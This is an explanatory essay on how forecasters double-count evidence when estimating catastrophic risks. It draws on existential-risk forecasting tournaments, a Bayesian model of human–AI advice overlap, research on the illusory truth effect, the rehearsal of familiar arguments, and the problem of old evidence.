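Keeping two numbers has drawbacks. It takes longer, and people may quote whichever number suits them. People are also tempted to shift their impression toward the consensus to avoid looking foolish. The biggest difficulty is that people can't choose to forget an estimate they have seen. Someone who read years ago that the risk is one in six may sincerely report an impression that still reflects that figure. The best protection is to write the impression down before looking at other people's estimates.

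Careless people's impressions also deserve little weight, even when they are independent. An independent impression is one formed without relying on other people's opinions, but it can still rest on the same evidence as theirs. If two analysts have read the same three books, anyone who pools their impressions still has to correct for the overlap, for example with the formula for correlated sources.

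### Published estimates of existential risk

Aird (2020) collected dozens of estimates of existential risk in a public spreadsheet and warned that they are "unlikely to be very independent". Many of the people who made these estimates had probably seen one another's figures or talked to one another at length.

Some of the entries show how the estimates are linked. Dave Denkenberger's model estimates that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% a year. It takes the yearly chance of war from Barrett and colleagues, and the consequences of a war from a survey of seven people, including Denkenberger. Anders Sandberg adapted this model and got 0.051%. An analyst who uses the 2% from Barrett and colleagues as a prior has already counted some of the evidence behind both figures. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly six even though Sandberg's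 comes from an adaptation of Denkenberger's model, so a gap between estimates doesn't prove that they are independent.

A person's estimate can depend on another estimate that they are reacting against. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at about 10%. James Fodor replied with 0.05% and said he was giving numbers largely to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

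Almost none of the spreadsheet's entries separate an impression from an all-things-considered credence. An exception is AI researcher Rohin Shah's estimate of about 5% for one kind of AI catastrophe, which Aird notes was Shah's opinion before updating on other people's views. The spreadsheet also gives a mean total risk of about 18% a century. This is a simple average of eight entries, some about extinction and one about whether present civilisation will survive, so it combines answers to different questions as well as overlapping opinions.

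### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having forecasters argue with one another. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated various risks from June to October 2022. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. They forecast first alone and then in teams, and won prizes for explanations that helped others. Their background material included earlier expert estimates where these existed.

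*The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce agreement. They produced very little. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave their estimates of the probability of human extinction through AI by 2100 in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The AI experts' initial private estimate was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high.

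Karger doesn't put much weight on even this small convergence. The change is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, but the forecasters had been debating in teams and reading the same news for months. Treating their forecasts as separate data points would be correlation neglect.

Neither group came around to the other's view during months of argument, even though each could see the other's figures, which shows that the two were not in one big cascade. Karger remembers an expert who based his forecasts on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The superforecaster was right to ask what the number was based on, but an informed opinion is some evidence for someone who can't find out the reasons for it.

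But the gap between the two groups doesn't show whether the members of each group formed their views independently. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, where people discuss these risks a great deal, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters form a small community of their own. For questions about the distant future, where nobody could check the answers, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may be because they have spent so much time discussing forecasts with one another. An analyst should therefore treat the tournament as closer to two overlapping bodies of opinion than to 169 separate ones.

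The gap also doesn't show that the groups had different evidence. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people worked through their disagreement in more depth. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger says participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments. Both groups thought very powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of some kind of AI disaster within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing, and some of it seemed to come from general beliefs about how fragile the world is.

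People who share their evidence and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred are mostly reporting different priors. Averaging their numbers averages those priors, and multiplying their odds as if each group had found separate evidence would be worse. Karger advises against assuming that the truth lies between the groups' estimates. He would work through the decision with each group's figure and see whether the choice changes.

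According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. On those questions, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's, so pooling helped despite the overlap in forecasters' evidence. However, people who did well on these short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as people who did badly.

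Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Pooling forecasts can't remove an error that nearly every forecaster shares. But the four underestimates probably have a common cause in the rapid improvement of language models, so a reader shouldn't count them as four independent reasons to trust these forecasters less.

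### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, given either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. These are the experts' medians.

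| Catastrophe caused by AI | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

Stating the forecasts this way separates evidence about the speed of AI progress from evidence about AI's danger. The analyst can then estimate for herself how likely rapid progress is. If she gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and, for simplicity, treats everything else as slow, she gets about 4.4% by 2100. METR's measurements should inform her estimate of the 30%. If she instead raised the panel's 10% because METR's measurements show fast progress, she would count the speed twice, since the 10% already assumes rapid progress.

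The panel's answers aren't independent confirmation of the tournament's either, because the same institute asked both groups and panel members may well know the earlier results. In 2022 the AI experts put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without any condition about speed. Where both groups answered the same question, the 2026 figures should mostly replace the older ones in her record.

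### Asking an AI for its estimate

An analyst can also ask a chatbot to estimate the probability of nuclear war. The chatbot may have learned from many of the articles she has read, so its answer can overlap heavily with what she already knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out the effects of treating such advice as independent.

Their medical example shows how large the error from double-counting can be when the prior is low. One person in a thousand has a certain disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83%. But if the AI has only reread the doctor's X-ray and always reaches the same answer, the probability is still 6.5%.

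Their general model covers partial overlap. A person and an AI each average some observations from a common pool, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's observations that the person already has. Someone who takes the two averages as independent counts the shared observations twice. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the AI's advice improves her estimate anyway, because it contains more new material than old. Above one half, weak advice makes her less accurate than she would be alone. It helps only if

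$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$$

where $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are the precisions of her prior, her own evidence and the AI's evidence.

Suppose her prior is worth ten observations and she has ten of her own. The AI has five, four of which she already has, so $\lambda$ is 0.8. Treating its answer as independent raises her expected squared error by about 6%. If she allowed perfectly for the overlap, the answer would lower that error by only 1.5%, because the one new observation is averaged with four she already has. Seeing the new observation by itself would lower it by nearly 5%. She therefore gains more by asking the AI which evidence it is using, and checking that evidence against her own record, than by asking for a probability.

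At this level of overlap, the AI would need more than twelve observations before its advice helped her, and by then it would be more accurate without her. She would do best to rely on whichever of them has more evidence. If a newer model draws more observations at random from the same pool, she will already have about the same proportion of them, so newer models don't necessarily overlap less with her.

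Amin and colleagues derive these results from theory and leave measuring the overlap in real fields to future work. They also assume that a person ignores the overlap completely, while many people correct for it at least partly when someone points it out. Still, $\lambda$ could easily exceed one half for a question like nuclear war, where there is little public evidence and the analyst has read most of it. The overlap may be even larger if she tells the chatbot her estimate before asking for its answer.

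## Hearing the same claim again

An analyst who asks a chatbot about nuclear war may get back only claims she has already read, but the repetition can still make them more convincing. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, even if they have no new reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Tracing sources isn't enough to prevent it, because familiarity can sway people even when they know they are seeing the same claim from the same person.

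### The experiments

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, were the first to report the effect. They held three sessions, two weeks apart, and in each one people rated their confidence in the truth of 60 plausible statements. Few participants would have known which ones were right. A true one was that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one was that the capybara is the largest marsupial. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. Participants became more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not in the others.

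The leading explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and readers mistake this ease for a sign that it is true. People also rate statements as truer when they rhyme or appear in an easily readable colour, even without repetition, which supports this explanation. A newer theory, compatible with this one, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions.

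Trusting claims that come easily to mind is often reasonable, because in daily life such claims are more often true. In the experiments, however, familiarity is not evidence that a statement is true, because the researchers choose which statements to repeat without regard to their truth.

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of 51 studies. When people rated the truth of repeated and new statements in the same session, they rated the repeated ones 0.53 standard deviations higher. When people rated the same statement twice, their ratings rose by 0.39 standard deviations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants and estimated the difference between repeated and new statements at 0.37. This estimate was corrected for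 publication bias, because small studies that found no effect seemed to be missing from the literature. Such corrections are less accurate when results vary as much as these do, but the effect is probably smaller than the earlier review suggested.

The effect can last for weeks. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested about 600 people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and found the effect each time.

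Most experiments repeat a statement only a few times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and asked how interesting the statements were. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times shown a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
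|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

A single earlier showing produced at least half of the total rise in both experiments, and after nine showings further repetition made no significant difference. The samples were small, at 51 and 57 people, and only about a third of those who signed up are in the final results, but the pattern was the same both times. If it holds for the analyst, the second time she hears a claim will affect her most, long before she notices how often people repeat it.

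In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants already knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

Repetition can also backfire. In an experiment that Hassan and Barber describe, Koch and Zerback put a sentence claiming that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations into a newspaper interview between one and seven times. Readers who saw it more often were more likely to suspect the speaker of trying to persuade them. This suspicion lowered their belief and partly hid the effect of familiarity.

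### From trivia to contested claims

Most studies of the effect use trivia, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. People have little reason to defend their views on trivia, so they might be less swayed by repetition when the subject matters to them.

In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) tested conspiracy theories, including one that a few bankers secretly engineered the financial crisis of 2007–2008. An earlier study had found that repetition increased perceived truth about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy theories, but its participants had also found the trivia more plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio therefore matched 36 conspiracy statements with 36 equally plausible false trivia statements. They showed 296 Americans half of each kind, then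 asked them to rate the truth of all 72 from 1 to 6.

Repetition raised the average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. These rises did not differ significantly in the main test, but a second analysis found a slightly larger rise for trivia. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* suggests that existing views on climate change don't protect people from the effect of repetition either. For news headlines, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17, less than half the 0.41 for ordinary statements. They suggest people may read headlines more warily.

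These experiments measure ratings of truth, and it isn't clear how to convert these into probabilities of catastrophe. If the scale from 1 to 6 ran evenly from 0% to 100%, the rise for conspiracy theories would be 1.6 percentage points. That would barely change a credence of 40% but would nearly double one of 2%. The shift at 2% may well be smaller, since repetition has the least effect on statements people find very implausible or very plausible.

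Repetition probably sways the analyst more when she judges the claims behind her estimate. "The warning system is unreliable" is plausible and hard for her to check, much like the statements researchers choose for these experiments. If hearing it again makes her more confident in it, her estimate of the chance of war will rise too.

### One voice that sounds like many

Repetition can also make an opinion seem more widely held, which matters to anyone who adjusts her credence to what other people think. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) told 177 students about five New Jersey homeowners who had discussed preserving open land, then asked them to estimate what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 57% among students who had read one supporting comment, 66% among those who had read three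 by the same man, and 72% among those who had read three by three different people.

Jim's repetition raised the ratings about 60% as much as two additional supporters did. Weaver and colleagues write that one person's repeated opinion had, on average, 90% of the influence of three people's. But that figure compares the final ratings rather than how far they rose, so it overstates how close one repeated voice came to three in this experiment. In a smaller study about choosing a chief executive, though, three comments from one employee affected participants' recommendations as much as comments from three employees.

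The students may have had a good reason for their higher estimates, since someone who keeps repeating a point may know that his neighbours agree. To test this explanation, the researchers gave 305 other students a single email from a member of an invented Belgian political party. Half of the test materials showed the email once, and the rest showed it three times, as though the email program had duplicated it. Students who saw the copies estimated that 44% of the party agreed with the writer, while those who saw it once estimated 38%. The difference remained among students who correctly reported that there was only one writer and that the copies were identical, even though the extra copies gave them no new evidence.

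Knowing a group's views helped people resist one member's repetition, but only briefly. Princeton students knew that most of their fellow students opposed creating professional schools, such as a law school. Some read one comment in favour by a student, and others read three by the same student. When they estimated student support immediately, on a scale from 1 to 7, repetition made no significant difference. When they first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article, the average estimate was 3.55 after one comment and 4.37 after three. Weaver and colleagues think the opinion still felt familiar after the delay, but students were less aware of why.

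An analyst who hears one commentator on four podcasts may come to believe that most specialists share his fears. If she then raises her estimate of the risk because the specialists agree, she counts his opinion several times. She can guard against this by naming the specialists she has in mind.

### What a repetition is worth

Outside the laboratory, a repetition is sometimes real evidence. Its weight is its likelihood ratio for someone who has already heard the claim once.

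Suppose a reporter has written that a country's missile-warning system has a fault. After reading his article, the analyst gives this claim a credence of 50%. A month later she hears him repeat it on a podcast. (The numbers are invented.)

He may have a stock of stories that he tells in four interviews out of five, whether or not they have held up. The ratio is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, and she should stay at 50%, even if she hears him tell the story on ten more podcasts.

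Suppose instead that before the podcast he asked a second technician about the story, and would have repeated it only if she confirmed it. If technicians confirm 90% of real faults and 30% of imaginary ones, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the analyst should move to 75%. The new evidence is the technician's confirmation, so the podcast would add nothing if the analyst had already heard about it.

Alternatively, he may have checked nothing but would have dropped the story if somebody had refuted it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody refutes a false story of this kind within a month, and that nobody refutes a true one. He would then tell a true story in 80% of his interviews and a false one in 48% (0.8 × 0.6). The ratio is 0.8/0.48, or 1.67, which raises the analyst's credence to 63%.

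His fondness for the story cancels out of this ratio, which depends only on how likely he was to have dropped a false claim. If she hears him again the next day, hardly anyone will have had time to refute him, so the ratio is close to 1. If he gave an interview a month after the article and left the story out, the ratio for his silence would be 0.2/0.52, and her credence should fall from 50% to 28%.

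Repetition can even count against a claim. If a government repeats its false denials more often than its true ones, the analyst should trust a denial less after hearing it ten times than after hearing it once.

To estimate the ratio, she should ask what the speaker did between the two occasions and who had a chance to correct him. Without some sign that he checked again or risked being refuted, she should assume the ratio is close to 1.

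### What reduces the effect

Ye and colleagues compared studies that handled the first exposure to a statement in different ways. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| At first exposure | Average effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Participants only read or heard the statements | 0.47 |
| Participants did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were | 0.42 |
| Participants judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 |
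| Researchers gave no warning that some statements might be false | 0.44 |
| Researchers gave such a warning | 0.34 |
| Researchers indicated that particular statements were false | −0.18 |

Judging truth at the first exposure almost removed the effect, and the remaining 0.10 was not clearly different from zero. This reduction persisted after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, but they cite experiments in which it disappeared after about two days. It may also depend on knowledge. Hassan and Barber describe research by Brashier and colleagues in which checking facts at first exposure weakened the effect, at least when participants knew enough to check them.

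General warnings made no detectable difference, whether given at first exposure or just before the final ratings. This result may understate how much warnings can help, because Ye and colleagues excluded studies designed to reduce the effect. They also mention an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues in which a warning helped people who were about to read the statements without judging them. Still, the analyst shouldn't count on a general resolution to be sceptical.

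Telling people that a particular statement was false had the largest effect, and they later rated such statements as less true than new ones. Corrections given some time after the statement seemed to work best, while simple labels had no reliable effect, but these comparisons rest on only seven and five results. This method also requires somebody to know that the claim is false, and often nobody does when it concerns a secret weapons programme or the behaviour of future AI systems.

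### Logging a claim at first hearing

The analyst can judge a claim when she first hears it and write her judgement, with the date, in her evidence record. She needs to write it down because the benefit of judging may fade within days, and the Princeton students became vulnerable to repetition within minutes. This advice is an inference from the experiments, which didn't involve such records.

When she hears the claim again, she should look up the entry and change her credence only if she finds a new origin or a new check. An engineer who discovered the fault on his own is a new origin. The reporter's second technician is a new check, and so is an official inquiry that could have refuted the claim but didn't. The month in which nobody refuted the reporter's story is also a weak check, if people could have refuted it.

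Recording the underlying observation also helps here, because repetition can influence the forecaster even when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues found an average repetition effect of 0.63 when the second version paraphrased the first and 0.36 when it was identical. The difference wasn't significant, and only 16 results involved paraphrases, but the results don't suggest that rewording weakens the effect.

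Suppose she logs the leaked memo in March with a ratio of 4, and moves from 2% to 7.5%. In April, a conference speaker mentions "growing concern about early-warning failures". She asks him what he means, learns that he has read the memo, adds the date to her entry for the memo and stays at 7.5%. In May, an article that looks like another retelling mentions that an inspector has tested the system and reproduced the fault. If, given the memo, she assigns the inspector's test a ratio of 1.5, she should move to 11%.

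A claim may feel familiar even though the forecaster has no entry for it in her record. She may have come across it before she started the record, so she should check whether her prior already reflects it before she gives it any weight.

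## Going over arguments you already know

An analyst can count evidence twice by rehearsing arguments that her credence already reflects, even if nobody repeats them to her. She is most tempted to do this when somebody raises an objection, which should lower her credence.

Yudkowsky's *One Argument Against An Army* illustrates the habit with an invented country, Freedonia, whose people suspect neighbouring Sylvania of causing meteor strikes on their cities. Their three arguments are that the meteors hit cities near the Sylvanian border, that Sylvania's stock markets behaved oddly beforehand, and that its ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". A doubter points out that Sylvania does billions in trade with Freedonia every year. A citizen who blames Sylvania lists the three arguments, decides that they outweigh the one against, and keeps his belief. A second doubter points out that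 Sylvania has no space programme. The citizen lists the same three arguments and again decides that they outweigh the one against. He is now surer, because he has weighed the matter twice and Sylvania looked guilty both times.

As an invented example, suppose he starts at odds of 1:4, each of his arguments has a likelihood ratio of 2, each objection has a ratio of 1/2, and all of them are conditionally independent. The last row adds three more objections of the same strength.

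| What he has heard | Odds if he counts everything once | Odds if he recites his support each time |
|---|---|---|
| His three arguments | 2:1 (67%) | 2:1 (67%) |
| One objection | 1:1 (50%) | 8:1 (89%) |
| Two objections | 1:2 (33%) | 32:1 (97%) |
| Five objections | 1:16 (6%) | 2,048:1 (99.95%) |

Suppose someone responds to each objection by going over the arguments he already had. Each objection should halve his odds, but they quadruple because he also multiplies them by 8 for arguments he has already counted. As long as the arguments he repeats are stronger than the objection, every objection makes him more confident.

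A milder version of this mistake is harder to spot. Someone may respond to each objection by repeating just enough supporting arguments she already knows to feel that she needn't change her mind, and so stay at 67%. She seems steady and reasonable, but after five objections her estimate should have fallen to 6%.

The citizen also counts arguments without weighing them, although the lack of a space programme is probably much stronger evidence than a ratio of 1/2 implies. And he exaggerates his evidence when he repeats it. By the second recital, he says that the ambassador who muttered about vengeance has "admitted it". An analyst with an evidence record can check what the ambassador said.

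### Two sound methods

There are two correct ways to deal with a new objection. The first is to adjust the current credence for the new objection alone. The citizen's odds go from 2:1 to 1:1 after the first objection and to 1:2 after the second. The second is to return to the original prior odds and multiply by the likelihood ratios for all the evidence so far, on both sides. This gives 1/4 × 8 × 1/4, or 1:2 again.

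Rehearsing familiar arguments mixes these two methods. The citizen starts from his current credence, as in the first method, but then multiplies by the strength of his whole case, as in the second. This counts his three arguments twice, because his current credence already reflects them.

Even a fair review of both sides double-counts evidence unless it starts from the original prior. Suppose that after each objection he reviews all the evidence, including every earlier objection, but starts from his current odds. After the first objection, he multiplies 2:1 by 8 × 1/2 and gets 8:1. After the second, he multiplies 8:1 by 8 × 1/4 and gets 16:1, or 94%.

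Adjusting the current credence is quicker and suits an analyst who meets new evidence every week, but old mistakes stay in the total. Suppose the citizen learns that Sylvania's central bank made a surprise announcement on the day its markets moved, so the movement isn't evidence about meteors. To remove that argument, he has to divide by the weight he gave it, which he may not remember. If he has a record, he can change the argument's likelihood ratio from 2 to 1 and recompute, which lowers his odds from 1:2 to 1:4.

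He is also right to consult old evidence when he judges how strong a new objection is, because he needs the objection's ratio given everything he has already counted. If he already knew that Sylvania was about to cancel its trade agreements, the trade figures would be a weaker objection, with a ratio of perhaps 0.8. But he can't use the ambassador's remark to cancel the objection, because the remark has no bearing on trade.

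People need to review their reasons now and then, or they will remember only that they had some. The analyst can do this on fixed dates, recalculating from her original prior each time. When an objection arrives between those dates, she should write down its likelihood ratio and her new credence before she rereads anything that supports her view. If she still holds the view, she can then explain why to the objector without counting her old reasons again.

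### Thinking without new information

The psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues studied what happens when people think about something without learning anything new about it. *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* (Tesser and Cowan, 1975) reports an experiment in which 64 students read descriptions of fictitious people, each made up of four or eight adjectives, and rated how much they liked each person from −7 to +7. For each student, the experimenters then picked four people the student had moderately liked or disliked, showed each description again and took it away. For the next 90 seconds, half the students thought about the person and the other half answered general knowledge questions. All the students then rated the person again.

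Of the ratings made after thinking, 52% were more extreme than before, compared with 39% of those made after the distraction. The whole difference came from the four-adjective descriptions, where the average rating moved 0.53 points further in its original direction after thought and 0.34 points back after distraction. For the eight-adjective descriptions, ratings changed by the same small amount after thought and distraction.

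Tesser and Cowan think people fill in what they haven't been told. A student who reads that someone is honest may conclude that the person is probably loyal too, and then like him for his loyalty. A short description leaves more room for such inferences. If this is correct, thinking directly produces double-counting, because the student inferred the loyalty from honesty he had already counted. Similarly, the analyst with the leaked memo can infer from one fault in the warning system that the maintenance is poor, then that officers hide problems from their superiors, and a week later feel she has three reasons to worry.

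The evidence for this explanation is only indirect. When the students listed their thoughts about each person, those who had spent the time thinking didn't list more thoughts that matched their first impression. An earlier experiment by Sadler and Tesser did find that difference. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (2011), by Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, gives a later explanation based on how people regard their own thoughts as well as how many they have.

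Stating an opinion may have a similar effect to thinking about it. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) expected people's attitudes to become more extreme as they expressed them repeatedly, and suspected that people also silently judge something each time they encounter it. An analyst who presents her estimate at six meetings could therefore hold a stronger view afterwards, even if nobody told her anything new.

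Thinking about a topic doesn't always make attitudes more extreme. *The Effect of Message Credibility, Need for Cognitive Closure, and Information Sufficiency* reports that thought made attitudes more extreme when they came from a credible source and less extreme when the source was less credible. In Min's 2005 dissertation, *Message-induced polarization and depolarization*, simply thinking about a topic made attitudes more extreme, while analysing the reasons for them made them less extreme. Both effects were small, but they give some support to writing out reasons instead of just thinking about the topic.

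### Imagining a disaster

Most of these experiments measured how much people liked something, but others have measured how likely people think an event is after imagining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students were asked before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated Carter's chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the imagined outcome as well made no further difference in either experiment.

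Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found the same pattern across studies of this kind. Koehler proposes that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they interpret the evidence as if the assumption were correct and neglect the alternatives, and some of the added confidence remains afterwards.

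Repetition can strengthen the effect, at least for emotional events. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine meetings with people they knew, in familiar places, that might happen within five years. Each student invented 90 events, 30 pleasant, 30 unpleasant and 30 neutral. The next day the students imagined half of the events four times and the rest once, then rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5.

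| Kind of event | Plausibility after imagining it once | After four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise for neutral events was not statistically significant. Szpunar and Schacter had told the students not to add details, but the students still rated the repeated events as more detailed. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in arousal, detail and ease of imagining. With 30 people, these correlations can't show which of those changes mattered.

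How easily people can imagine examples also seems to affect how they treat small probabilities. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors took a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

How far should anyone rely on these findings? The samples are small and the participants were mostly students. Tormala and colleagues refer to "repeated demonstrations" that thought makes attitudes more extreme, but repeated demonstrations aren't the same as large replications planned in advance. The FLoRA Replication Atlas' page *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, which pairs findings from that journal with attempts to repeat them, includes neither Carroll's experiments nor those of Tormala and colleagues. Their absence doesn't mean that anyone tried to replicate them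 and failed. But of the journal's studies that the atlas does pair with a replication, 21 have a failed one and 12 a successful one, so an untested result from the same journal deserves some caution. (Replicators may choose findings they already doubt, which would make that record look worse than it should.)

None of these studies covered catastrophes either. The closest match is probably the unpleasant events, but students rated their plausibility, not their probability. After four repetitions, they rated unpleasant events about as plausible as neutral ones.

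Still, people who work on catastrophic risks spend months doing what these students did for minutes. They write scenarios in which a radar fault leads to war or an AI system escapes control, and revise them until every step is vivid. The experiments suggest that this work could raise their estimates even if they learned nothing from it. Each added detail also makes a scenario less probable, even though it makes the scenario easier to picture, because all the details have to come true together.

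A writer can guard against this effect by recording her credence before she begins a scenario and comparing it with her credence afterwards. If it has risen, she should check whether she learned anything that justifies the increase. If Koehler is right that the effect works by drawing attention away from the alternatives, spending as long on a scenario in which the radar fault causes no catastrophe should also help.

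### When old evidence can count again

Changing an estimate without new observations isn't always a mistake, although it was treated as one in every example so far. People can also learn by thinking, which is how mathematicians learn most of what they know.

Philosophers know this difficulty from the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). In 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Physicists took this as strong support for relativity. But astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years. If someone is already certain of the evidence $E$, so that $P(E) = 1$, conditioning on it changes nothing:

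$$P(H \mid E) = P(H)$$

By this reasoning, Mercury's orbit could not have made anyone more confident in relativity in 1915.

Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that physicists had discovered a logical connection in 1915. They already knew Mercury's orbit, but they hadn't known that general relativity implied it. Standard probability theory can't represent such a discovery, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, as if the reasoner had already worked out everything her beliefs imply. Garber proposed a less demanding version, in which a person can be unsure whether a theory implies a given result and can update when she finds out.

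Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physicist gives relativity a 10% chance of being true before anyone has calculated whether it matches the known orbit. She thinks it has a 90% chance of matching if it is true and a 5% chance of matching by luck if it is false. Learning that it matches therefore has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises her odds from 1:9 to 2:1. She counts this discovery once, so rereading the calculation the next day doesn't change her odds.

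Garber showed that learning a connection can raise a credence, but further conditions are needed to say when it should. A second objection is that Mercury's orbit also supports relativity for a student today who learned the theory and the calculation in the same lecture, with no moment of discovery. For her, the useful question is how confident she would be without the evidence from the orbit, which is the method of going back to a prior that predates the evidence. Garber instead addresses whether a person who already knows the evidence should change her mind today.

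Pruss (2015), in *Counting up arguments*, suggests a way to calculate how much a newly discovered argument is worth. He takes each argument to be valid and singles out its one controversial premise. Before anyone finds the arguments, the premises and the conclusion are all independent, and each has a probability of 1/2. Discovering an argument for the conclusion means learning that if the premise is true, so is the conclusion. This rules out every case in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. With $m$ arguments for the conclusion and $n$ against it, counting the remaining cases gives

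$$P(\text{conclusion}) = \frac{2^m}{2^m + 2^n}$$

Three arguments for and one against give 80%. Each argument doubles or halves the odds, as in the Freedonian example.

The odds double because Pruss gives each premise an even chance. If the premise of a supporting argument has probability $p$, the same reasoning gives a likelihood ratio of $1/(1-p)$. An argument with a 90% premise multiplies the odds by 10, while one with a 20% premise multiplies them by only 1.25. Two arguments for the same conclusion that rest on the same controversial premise raise the odds no more than one of them would.

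In this model, a new argument can also lower the probability of its own premise. Suppose an analyst gives nuclear war a 2% chance and some premise a 50% chance, treats them as independent, and then discovers that the premise would make war certain. Her credence in war should rise to 3.9%, but her credence in the premise should drop to about 2%, because she has just ruled out nearly all the cases in which it was true. It would be a mistake to keep the premise at 50% and raise the chance of war to match. Real arguments about catastrophe are rarely valid in this strict sense, so these figures are best used to judge the direction of the change.

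### Naming what changed

These cases suggest a test for anyone whose credence has changed after a period of thought. She should be able to name a new premise, a new inference or a flaw in something she previously accepted, and it shouldn't already be in her evidence record.

Suppose the analyst has known for years that two countries' warning systems contain the same chip, and that the chip fails in extreme cold. She then realises that both systems could fail on the same night. This is a new inference, even though she has observed nothing new. If she gives it a ratio of 1.5, her estimate of war goes from 2% to 3%. She records the inference with the date, so the next time it frightens her she can see that she has already counted it. If all she can say is that she reread the memo and found it alarming, she should go back to 2%.

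If she finds a flaw, she recalculates from the original prior. For example, if she notices that she entered one false alarm under two names, she deletes the duplicate and works out the total again.

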